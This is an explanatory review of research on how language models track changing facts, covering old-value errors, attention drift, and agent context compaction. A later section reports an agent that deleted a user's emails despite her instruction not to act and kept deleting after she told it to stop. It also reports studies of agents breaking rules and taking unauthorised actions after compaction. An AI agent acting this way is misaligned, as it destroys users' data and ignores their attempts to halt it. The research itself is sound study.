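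A move combines a removal and an addition. Given "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the model puts a removal tag on the apple and a second tag at Box 1 that marks the apple as present there. Erasing either tag has about the same effect as erasing the corresponding tag in a plain removal or addition.

Global removal should cause errors when the same word matters in two places. Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0". This doesn't change what is in Box 3, but it puts a removal tag on "hat". When the model gathers the contents of Box 3, the tag lowers the hat's ranking and the model leaves it out. Tang and colleagues tested this and two other cases with 300 texts each. In the texts where the model had wrongly left the object out, they erased the tag in one layer to see whether the model would then include the object.

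| Case | Wrongly left out, 13B | Wrongly left out, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The hat instruction produces the highest failure rates, but it is strange. A person might also leave the hat out, assuming that the writer meant Box 3. The pills are a fairer test because the instruction makes sense, and the 70B model still failed on it more than a quarter of the time. The model rarely failed on the peach, so its 50% repair rate there is based on about three texts.

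The repair rates are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the best layer. They are still good evidence that the tag causes many of the errors with the hat and the pills. Repair worked less well for the 13B model with the peach, probably because the model must also detect that the return came after the removal.

If the director cancels the projector for a rehearsal but still needs one on 19 June, the charity's agent could make the same mistake and drop the projector from both lists. It is unknown whether today's commercial agents have this weakness. Researchers ran all these interventions on small or older open models. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024 and was already much less prone to the error than the 13B model.

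### When the next word depends on the state

In another kind of task, models do seem to have an up-to-date estimate of the state at every point in the text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters from hidden Markov processes. Each process moves randomly between a few hidden states and emits a letter at each step. An observer has to estimate the state from the letters alone.

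Suppose a process has two states. In the first, it emits F nine times out of ten, and in the second, twice out of ten. After each letter, it changes state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with even odds and sees an F should give the first state a probability of

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82

and then allow for a possible change of state:

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.76

The resulting pair of probabilities, 0.76 and 0.24, is the observer's belief state. It changes with every letter and determines the best prediction of the next letter.

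Balcells and colleagues tested models on 40 processes, using strings of 20,000 letters. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, simple probes could recover the correct belief state from the activations. The peak fit for each combination of model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers shuffled the belief states so that these no longer matched the activations, the fit was extremely poor.

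They also replaced the activations at the last ten letters with those for a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief state, while a random belief state had no such effect. But a belief state includes the probabilities of the next letter, and those could explain the change in predictions. In two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief state than these probabilities do. Whether the models use this extra information in later predictions is unresolved.

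This appears to contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that their models kept no readable account of the boxes, but the difference between the tasks could explain the results. Every letter depends on the hidden state, so a model that predicts letters needs an estimate of that state at every step. In the boxes task, knowing what is in Box 4 barely helps predict the next operation, and a full account becomes useful only if a question about that box comes up. Evidence from Othello, where the legal moves depend on the whole position, fits this explanation. Fagnou and colleagues note that earlier researchers recovered the board from the activations of a model trained on records of Othello games.

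But the two tasks also differ in other ways. A belief state here is a handful of probabilities, while tracking the boxes means placing many objects in seven boxes. The models also had thousands of letters to learn each process from, but only a few sentences about each set of boxes. And predicting letters requires much less memory. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of an ideal observer who sees only the last four or so letters. A transformer could work out a good estimate afresh at each position from recent letters alone, whereas the contents of a box may depend on the first sentence of the text.

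A fairer comparison would use the boxes task for both conditions. In one version, the text would state the contents of a random box after every operation, so the model would always need to know what every box contains. In the other, the question would come only at the end. If global probes did much better in the first version, the need to predict the contents after each operation would explain the difference.

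Most of an agent's work resembles the second version. The messages about parking, chairs and projectors are just as predictable whether the workshop is on 12 June or 19 June. If the agent's model behaves like those that Tang and colleagues studied, it settles on a date when it books the coach, with both dates still in its context, rather than when the director's message arrives.

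## Why models answer with outdated values

Suppose the charity's director orders sandwiches for the volunteers' lunch, then changes the order to soup, then curry, and finally pizza. The speakers' dinner is pasta throughout. If the agent orders pasta for the volunteers, it has confused the lunch with another variable, the dinner. Ordering soup is an old-value error. To avoid it, the model has to work out which of the four lunch orders came last, although all four match the question "What is for lunch?" equally well.

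In people, psychologists call the second difficulty proactive interference, which occurs when something learned earlier gets in the way of recalling something newer.

### Interference from repeated overwriting

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a standard experiment on human memory to test language models. The model reads a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: plunger", then must give the latest value for every category. The stream covers 46 categories in shuffled order, with 3 to 400 values for each. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one. As updates increased, wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream, and with the most updates models often gave values that had never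 appeared.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun kept the stream of updates the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was nearly perfect with two categories and below 5% with all 46. Input length can't explain that drop, but overwriting doesn't clearly explain it either, because the number of old values per category stayed the same while the number of answers grew.

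Telling models to forget earlier updates to a category raised scores by less than ten points at 100 updates, and their wrong answers then clustered around the values given just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange in which the model had already answered the question and then received a new task helped more. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. Reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts in only one of four comparisons. These tests ended in May 2025, and later reasoning models have done much better on tests that simply overwrite values.

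Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams but asked for either the first value or the latest. All 39 models did better overall on the first value. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. When models got the latest value wrong, 56.1% of the errors were earlier values from the right category and only 0.7% came from another category. In most of the other cases the model gave no value at all, which may not be due to interference. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the weakness to the transformer architecture. However, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 on the first value and 170 on the latest, out of about 188, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22. The architecture alone can't explain a gap that varies this much between models.

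### Matched texts with and without overwrites

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) introduces Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), a benchmark for studying what models' wrong answers contain and why models give them. Its simplest task reassigns one variable several times and adds unrelated lines to reach a set length. When the variable was never overwritten, Qwen2.5-7B stayed nearly perfect. With two old values, its accuracy fell from 91% at 20 lines to 70% at 80 lines. With eight, it fell from 51% to 38%. Greater length therefore made errors more common but did not cause them on its own. Of the model's 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable.

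When the model answered with one of the eight old values, it most often gave the most recent one, which accounted for 44% of these errors, compared with 12.5% if it had picked at random. Chattaraj and Raj found the opposite under light load, where most wrong values came from early in the stream. The difference may be because their models had to follow 46 interleaved categories rather than one variable.

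The figure of 331 out of 333 is partly due to the task, since the unrelated lines offered few other values to confuse with the right one. CICM also has 1,200 dialogues in which a user keeps revising preferences for meals, music and ways of learning. Qwen2.5-7B answered 471 of these correctly, gave an old value in 589 and gave another variable's value in 76. Old values still made up 81% of its errors.

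Some of these errors are understandable, because in half of the dialogues the user later says they are "still thinking about" the old choice, which a person might take as a change of mind. When Guo and colleagues reworded the remark to say that the choice was no longer current, accuracy in those dialogues rose from 12.3% to 62.5% for Qwen and from 79.7% to 98.5% for GPT-4o. Even with the clearer wording, moving the remark closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of answering with the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position.

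Stronger models can handle far more overwritten values. With 256 old values, GPT-4o answered with one of them in 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length, answered all 36 correctly.

### Logs with 2,048 operations

The benchmark's hardest task requires more than finding the latest value. Sixteen slots in a warehouse or a software release system each hold one item, and a log lists operations that each rotate the contents of two, three or four slots. The model must ignore operations that were tests or were aborted. After 2,048 operations, it must name the item in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, while guessing would get two or three. Both got all 40 right when the prompt gave the final contents of the slots instead of the log.

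It is doubtful that these failures are, as Guo and colleagues present them, the same problem in a harder setting. In nine of Opus's 22 failures, the answer reached the output limit of 128,000 tokens. The other 13 answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. But with only 16 items and hundreds of moves, nearly every item had probably been in nearly every slot, so almost any wrong answer would count as an old value. The operations are also exchanges, which are much harder for current models than replacements.

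Opus's answers suggest that its errors are slips in a long calculation. All 31 of its completed answers describe tracing the slot backwards through the log. In one that Guo and colleagues checked, the trace was correct for 210 moves and then went wrong at a rotation of four slots. At that pace, a trace through the whole log takes about 280 moves. A model that got each move right 99.8% of the time would finish such a trace without a mistake 57% of the time, which is close to the 58% of Opus's completed answers that were correct.

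### What happens inside the model during an error

To explain the simpler errors, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read the current value of a preference from open models' activations at the point where the model answers. When the models gave an old value, the probes still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, out of 21 possible values. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it only 3% to 6%. The current value was therefore still present in the activations, though slightly harder to read than when the model answered correctly.

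By contrast, Ravulapalli and colleagues had found that their probe could barely read overwritten links. The CICM probe's task may have been easier because the same 21 values recur throughout the dialogues. Neither result shows whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

The next question is where the model looks. An attention head compares a query at the current token with a key at each earlier one, and copies more from the tokens whose keys score higher. For each head at the answer position, Guo and colleagues calculated

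old-value share = A(old) / (A(old) + A(current))

where A is the total attention on the old or current values. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly, after an adjustment for length. They call this tilt attention drift. Despite the name, it occurs within a single pass through the text and is not a gradual change over a long task.

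The evidence for this explanation is uneven. In Llama, the difference between wrong and correct answers was only 1.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. Across five models, conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values compared with texts of the same length, but this also happened when the models answered correctly. The shift is apparently common but only sometimes large enough to change the answer.

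Replacing parts of the computation gives stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues took 120 texts on which Qwen failed and renamed the variable in the earlier assignments, so that the old values no longer belonged to the variable in question. Qwen answered these versions correctly. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one. The two runs differ in how strongly Qwen favors the current value over the old one, and the table shows how much of this difference each replacement removed.

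| Component copied from the successful run | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Activations in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Activations in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys at the old values | 49.2% |
| Key at the current value | −21.3% |

The model seems to select a value late, and the old values' keys are a large part of why it selects the wrong one. But the copied keys come from a text in which those values belong to other variables. The result therefore shows that old values compete because they match the variable's name, but it doesn't show how the model represents their order.

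Later text can also lead a model to answer with the old value. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, correcting the key at the update fixed 92.8% of errors when the question came immediately afterwards. The same correction fixed only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came between the update and the question. In 82 of 121 failures, the model favoured the current value just after the update and switched to the old one later.

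### Five old values against one

Guo and colleagues use a model with a single attention layer to show how a value can lose without disappearing. Attention turns scores into shares that add up to 1. If sᵢ is the score of value i, its share is

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose the current lunch order, pizza, has a score of 1.0 and five earlier orders each have a score of 0.8. Since e^1.0 is 2.72 and e^0.8 is 2.23, the five old orders add up to 11.13, and all six add up to 13.85. Pizza gets 2.72/13.85, or 20% of the attention, while the old orders get 16% each, or 80% together. If the model copies a value with a probability equal to its share, as the argument assumes, it will order the wrong lunch four times out of five. Each further revision adds another old order and lowers the current order's share, even if its score is still 1.0.

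This can't be the whole explanation. In the CICM experiments on these models, the software always chose the most likely token. In the example, that would be pizza, by 20% to 16%. For the model to answer "soup", soup must overtake pizza on its own, either in attention or in a later layer.

The way a model encodes position could lead it to answer with an outdated value. Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on their distance as a sum of waves. With a single wave that repeats every ten tokens, the score at distance d is cos(2πd/10). If the current value is one token back and an old value is five back, their scores are 0.81 and −1, and the current value gets about six times as much attention. After five more tokens of text, the distances are six and ten and the scores are −0.81 and 1, so the old value gets about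 six times as much attention, even though the order of the values hasn't changed. Real attention heads combine many waves and can learn other signs of order, so the example shows only that this way of encoding position doesn't guarantee a preference for the latest value.

One attention head in Pythia-160M behaved much as the argument predicts. When the model answered with an old value, the strongest old value received about 1.3 times as much attention as the current one. The head gave old values 60% of its attention to the variable's values in these cases, compared with 25% when the model answered correctly.

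For the current value to keep half the attention against k equally strong old values, its score must exceed each of theirs by ln k. That margin is only 1.6 for five old values and 5.5 for 256, so a model that learned a strong enough preference for the latest value could handle a very long list of revisions.

### Redirecting attention

If models answer with old values because they give too much attention to them, shifting attention to the current value should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this without retraining the models. They used a simple program to find the current and old values in each dialogue. Then, at selected attention heads, they raised the attention scores of the current value's tokens and lowered those of the old values' tokens by the same amount. For comparison, they left attention unchanged and added a sentence just before the question that stated the current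 value.

| Model | Original accuracy | Attention redirected | Reminder added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 42% | 99% |

For the first five models, the size of the adjustment varied with the input. Adjusting random heads or positions in these models did not produce comparable gains, and reversing the adjustment lowered accuracy. The last two models received a fixed adjustment, which barely helped the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

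This is good evidence that attention can determine which value the model gives, but not that misdirected attention caused every error that redirecting it fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, redirecting attention corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors, even though attention barely differed between right and wrong answers. Redirecting attention is also not a practical repair, because the program that finds the current value could answer the question itself.

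### Overwriting or length?

*When Context Changes* and the earlier interference studies attribute outdated answers mainly to repeated overwriting. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, rank the causes differently. They wrote logs in which services gain and lose permission to use resources, then asked whether a particular service may now use a particular resource. The logs came in pairs that differed only in the order of the last two events for that permission, so the right answer was "approve" for one and "deny" for the other.

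Guo and Guo independently varied the number of events for the permission in question, the number of events for other permissions, and the total length of the log, filling the remaining space with neutral lines. They measured AUC, the probability that the model favors "deny" more strongly on a log where denial is correct than on one where approval is correct. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

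| Change in the log | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 17 events for the permission in question | −0.015 | +0.007 |
| From 8 to 40 events for other permissions | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| From 64 to 256 lines | −0.09 | −0.12 |

The margins of error for the first row allow for a loss of up to about 0.07, so overwriting may do some harm, but in this test it did less than either of the others. CICM found much more harm from overwriting. In its test with 256 old values, Qwen2.5-7B got none of 36 questions right, but it got all 36 right when the same number of updates went to a different record. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement.

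Differences between the tasks could explain their different results. A permission in the access logs has only two possible values, so going from 3 events to 17 adds no new wrong answers, and many of the old events agree with the current one, whereas every revision in CICM adds another wrong candidate. The access logs also contain many similar events about other services and resources, which a model could mistake for the relevant one. Even the shortest histories in the access logs contained two outdated events, so the experiment did not test histories without overwriting.

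The measures differ too. If a model gives "deny" a probability of 0.9 on the log where denial is correct and 0.7 on the one where approval is correct, it denies both requests and gets one wrong, but AUC counts the pair as correctly ranked. Old events could therefore push a model towards one answer without changing its AUC. The answer format also affects how many old-value errors appear in a test. On another benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 70% on both free-response and multiple-choice questions, but Guo and colleagues found that old values made up 82% of its free-response errors and 29% of its multiple-choice errors.

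Guo and Guo found that a permission's own history interfered with the model's answers when the text contained little else. Qwen2.5-14B made errors in 2% to 6% of cases when given only the permission's last two events, and in 18% to 31% when given the last four, although the last line always determined the correct answer. Guo and Guo suggest that in long logs the effect of the other text is large enough to hide this one.

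A third study shows how both accounts could be partly right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given options in a single pass, without writing anything. The logs record people joining and leaving projects, and Jev has to say which projects one person belongs to at the end. Of its 145 errors, 134 were an earlier state of the right person, and only three confused one person with another. By that count, the problem is old values. But changing the log gave a different picture:

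| Log with 16 updates for the person in question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| That person's entries moved together to the end | 64% |
| The same, with essay text in place of other people's entries | 99% |
| Only that person's entries | 100% |

Jev could follow all 16 updates when no similar records surrounded them, even in a text of the original length. Other people's records made it lose some of the updates, which looked like an old-value error. The content of a wrong answer is therefore poor evidence of its cause. If the matched texts without overwrites had been harder, the figure of 331 out of 333 would not show that overwriting was to blame.

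Model size may also matter. A 4-billion-parameter open model of the same kind got only 67% right even when the log contained only the relevant person's entries. Small models may have trouble with a variable's own history, and larger ones mainly with similar records around it. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same logs, varying the number of old values (starting from zero), the number of similar records and the log length, and scoring both free answers and rankings.

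The two accounts suggest different precautions for the charity's agent. If old values cause the errors, deleting the message about 12 June once the date has changed would help. If similar records cause them, keeping the workshop's messages apart from those about other events would help more.

### Decisions after constraints change

CICM also contains 24 planning problems that resemble the charity's. In half of them, the model books a venue, a caterer and a shuttle as cheaply as possible while a series of instructions sets, overrides and withdraws requirements on capacity, diet and budget. In the other half, it schedules sessions in shared rooms. Each history contains 24 or 96 instructions. Using an outdated requirement would often lead to a different plan.

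Four reasoning models each received 96 prompts with the full history. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the best action in 95, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 92, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 88. In the remaining cases the model gave no usable answer, usually because the format was wrong or the output was cut off. No usable answer followed an outdated requirement. Reasoning models can therefore use revised constraints when making decisions, even when the old ones are still in the context.

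These conditions made the task easier for the models. The longer histories added instructions about other projects rather than further changes to the same project, and the prompts stated which instructions took priority. The prompts also asked for a plan that met the current requirements, which prompted the model to work those out first. The charity's agent gets no such cue before it books the coach, and models sometimes fail to apply a rule even when they can state it.

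## Summaries, ledgers and explicit records of state

In the tests of outdated values, the model always had the full history. An agent that works for hours often has less to work from. Its harness may replace the history with a summary, store it in a file and retrieve a few passages when they seem relevant, or have the model keep a ledger, which is its own written record of the state. After a few hours of work for the charity, a summary might record that the workshop is on 19 June and that the next step is to pay the hall's deposit. A search for "deposit" might return the hall's invoice and two messages about prices. A ledger might list the date, the hall and the treasurer. All three could omit the rule about the treasurer's approval, and an agent working from them would have no way of knowing that the rule was missing.

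### What a summary is for

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's compaction prompt, an instruction to write a "handoff summary" for another model that will resume the task. The summary should include progress and decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps, and any critical data. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 such prompts from widely used agents and found that 21 include instructions to record decisions or next steps.

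A model that follows such a prompt writes down what its successor needs to continue the work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that this is why rules disappear, since the successor can continue without them, though not correctly. A lost rule is also harder to recover than a lost fact about the work. An agent that forgets which parts of a program it has written can look at the files, but a request to leave the billing code alone may exist only in the conversation.

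Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions that real users had given a coding agent before a compaction, across 44 sessions, and checked which ones the next summary preserved. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Language models both extracted the instructions and judged whether they were preserved. The overall loss was 19% with the first judge and 24.5% with a second.

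In another of their tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not downloading the original. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt asked for summaries to include constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule missing from one rarely returns in a later one. Some of the rise may reflect the mix of models, because models differ in how often they compact their context and in how many rules they omit. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

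However, the cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not start it. The cheating could even have caused some of the omissions, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to write it down. An agent that obeys a rule until compaction removes it, then breaks it, would be better evidence that losing a rule changes behaviour.

### The deleted emails

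An incident from February 2026 seems to fit that description. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she said she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". Screenshots show her telling the agent to stop three times within about two minutes while it kept running commands to delete old email. She eventually ran to the computer that hosted it.

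Yue's report is well documented, but the diagnosis is her own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents it as hers. Confirming it would require the summary that OpenClaw wrote, which would show whether the instruction was still there. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every such instruction she could find, but said she might have missed something. Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while a conference speaker quoted in Fortune (2026) said the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's messages telling it to stop, since she sent them after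 it had started deleting.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation under controlled conditions. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox with the instruction not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails after it in 30 of them.

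Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so the missing instruction is a likely cause, though not the only one. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In the session they show in detail, the summary omitted the instruction and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam.

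### Taking a rule out and putting it back

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, studied the same problem with more models and more kinds of rules. In one task, a rule forbids the agent to email anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of unrelated work, a user asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program then checks the recipient, so nobody has to judge whether the agent broke the rule. Chen ran nine such tasks with seven models under seven conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table covers the three conditions relevant here, each with 27 runs per model, and shows how often the models did what the rule forbids.

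| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full history | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The models never broke the rule while they could see it, but compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. Chen notes that DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction (16 of 27 runs) than when it had never been given the rule (10 of 27). That difference could easily be chance.

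A language model then judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary left it out. These figures cover five of the models and include some episodes in which Chen had deliberately interfered with the summary. A separate check of 81 episodes after compaction, using a majority vote of three judges, gave rates of 0% and 40%.

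This is still a correlation, because a model that writes careful summaries might also be a careful agent. Chen therefore edited a summary and gave it to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored. Because the summary was otherwise the same, this test can establish that the omission caused the violations within this task. The model also obeyed the rule when given the full 5,900-token history, so length alone was not the problem, at least at that modest length.

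In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. It used the five rules that are specific to an organisation, with 15 runs for each combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Much of GLM's success in the main test clearly came from its summaries, because it broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's. The summariser affects the violation rate more than the agent does, but both matter. The rate ranges from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's when averaged over the three agents, and from 29% for Claude to 55% for DeepSeek when averaged over the summaries. Chen's conclusion that the summariser, and not the agent, drives the failure is therefore a little too strong.

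The type of rule made an even bigger difference. Compaction raised violations of organisational rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, from 0% to 50%. For four safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, it raised them only to 6%. Models have learned in training to refuse most requests that would break these safety norms, so losing the written rule has little effect. They have no such training for one charity's requirement that its treasurer approve every payment, so they depend on the written rule.

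The effect of compaction also depends on where a rule comes from. Many harnesses never summarise the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions at the start of the context. When Chen put the organisational rules there, compaction had no effect on violations in three models. When a user had given the same rules in conversation, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Tom's Hardware notes that Yue, too, had given her instruction in conversation. After the deletions, the agent said it would add her request as a permanent rule.

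Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, gives any rule this protection. The harness copies the rule word for word into a place that compaction doesn't touch and reinserts it after every summary. This added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% in all seven models. It still worked when the relevant rule was among 15 others. With pinning, agents still carried out 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

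Chen's harness pins rules that it can quote, but users often express rules in passing, so someone has to recognise them first. Wang and colleagues automated this step with a small model that reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting instruction into a separate list. The list kept between 90% and 95% of such instructions, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. With the list added to the summary, another model chose the permitted response out of two in 93% to 96% of cases, up from about 54%, which is little better than chance.

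### Omissions and false entries

An agent that emails the lawyer after compaction has lost the rule from its context, so it has not failed to track the rule. Constraint drift can still occur, with violations increasing over a long task, because each compaction may drop the rule. In a further test by Chen, the violation rate rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

It is harder to explain why the model that wrote the summary left out the rule, because that model did have it. The model may have lost track of the rule, or it may have given it lower priority than everything else. Chen's results favour the second explanation. When the limit on a summary's length fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, although the rule was equally easy to find in the history each time. The omission therefore looks like a bad decision about what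 to keep when space was short. The headline figure also depends on the length of the summaries, since the violation rate in this test was 7% at 300 words and 28% at 15.

Some summaries contain false statements, a few of which are tracking failures in the full sense. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, describes a task in which Ben Mehta approves a change at step 1 and withdraws his approval at step 3. The agent's summary says that he approved it, subject to a condition. This is an old-value error, and the next instance of the agent cannot detect it. In Chu's tests on new tasks, 18 of the 42 summaries with a false approval presented a withdrawn approval as valid.

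Such entries were rare. In one large set, Chu confirmed false approvals in 0.1% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3% of those by gpt-oss-20b, both small open models. To measure their effect, Chu restarted the agent from the same point with the false sentence replaced by harmless filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The size of the harm is uncertain because Chu chose the first comparison after seeing the data and the effect was smaller in the second.

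Summaries can also distort the task itself. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs on a benchmark of everyday app tasks back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out an entry in its summary. The most common pattern, in 15 runs, was an entry that changed the meaning of the user's request. In one case, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. In the summary, this became a plan to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found. Removing entries unsupported by either the tools' output or the previous summary raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2 to 9 percentage points.

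No fact changed in the film example, so the error was a misreading of the request rather than a failure to follow changes. A ledger tests tracking more cleanly. Its only purpose is to record the state, so if that record is wrong, the model that wrote it has failed at tracking.

### Reading a log or its current state

Results on Guo and Guo's access logs show how much an accurate record of state helps a model. Each decision in the logs comes from a ranked office, and a lower office can't overturn a higher one's decision. Some permissions expire, and others depend on membership of a group. Each score below is the average of a model's accuracy on requests it should approve and its accuracy on requests it should refuse, so guessing gives 50%.

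Qwen2.5-14B scored 83% after 8 events and 48% after 256. Its errors leaned toward refusal. With 64 events, it wrongly refused 11 of 19 requests where an office had withdrawn a permission and later restored it. An agent with this weakness would be more likely to withhold a payment the treasurer had eventually approved than to make an unapproved one.

Guo and Guo then replaced the log with a list of the permissions, memberships and other conditions that held at the time of the request. After 256 events, this list averaged about 27 lines, and Qwen2.5-14B scored 85% with the list alone but 67% when it also received the log.

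Stronger models can work from the log for longer. In the next table, software built the list of current facts automatically.

| Model | Events in the log | From the log | From the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,024 | 55% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 95% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 87% | 99% |

Guo and Guo define a model's horizon as the shortest log at which the model scores at least 10 percentage points higher from the state than from the log, with a margin of error that excludes zero. The horizon is at or below 256 events for Qwen2.5-72B and about 1,024 for gpt-oss-120b. The second figure is borderline, because in another run at that length gpt-oss-120b scored 90% from the log and only 9 points higher from the state. The result was clearer on a separate benchmark about export shipments, with different rules and fresh wording.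 On that benchmark, gpt-oss-120b scored 98% from a log of 256 events but only 72% from one of 1,024, compared with 100% from the state.

The horizon depends on the model and the task, so these numbers are weak evidence about the best commercial models, which Guo and Guo did not test as readers and which probably have longer horizons. Below the horizon, a state record may still be preferable because it uses fewer tokens. For a single decision at 1,024 events, gpt-oss-120b used about 28,000 tokens with the log and 1,300 with the state record.

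### Retrieving two messages out of eleven

An agent that keeps its whole history in a file can search it instead of summarising it. Most search tools rank passages by how well their wording matches the query, which is less reliable when a fact has changed several times. Guo and Guo prove a limit on how well such ranking can work.

Suppose the charity's history contains eleven messages about the coach. The first books it, and the other ten alternately cancel and rebook it, so the coach ends up booked. In a second version, the last two messages are swapped, so the coach ends up cancelled. The agent retrieves two of the messages, choosing them without regard to their order.

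Five of the messages cancel the coach and five book it again, and nothing in the wording of either group helps the search tool pick out the last one. The chance that the tool retrieves at least one of the last two messages is therefore at most 2 × 1/5, or 40%. In the remaining 60% of cases, the agent sees the same two messages whichever version is true, so it can only guess and will be wrong half the time. Its error rate is therefore at least 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

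In general, if a fact has changed through m messages and the agent retrieves b of them, the error rate is at least

1/2 − b/(m − 1)

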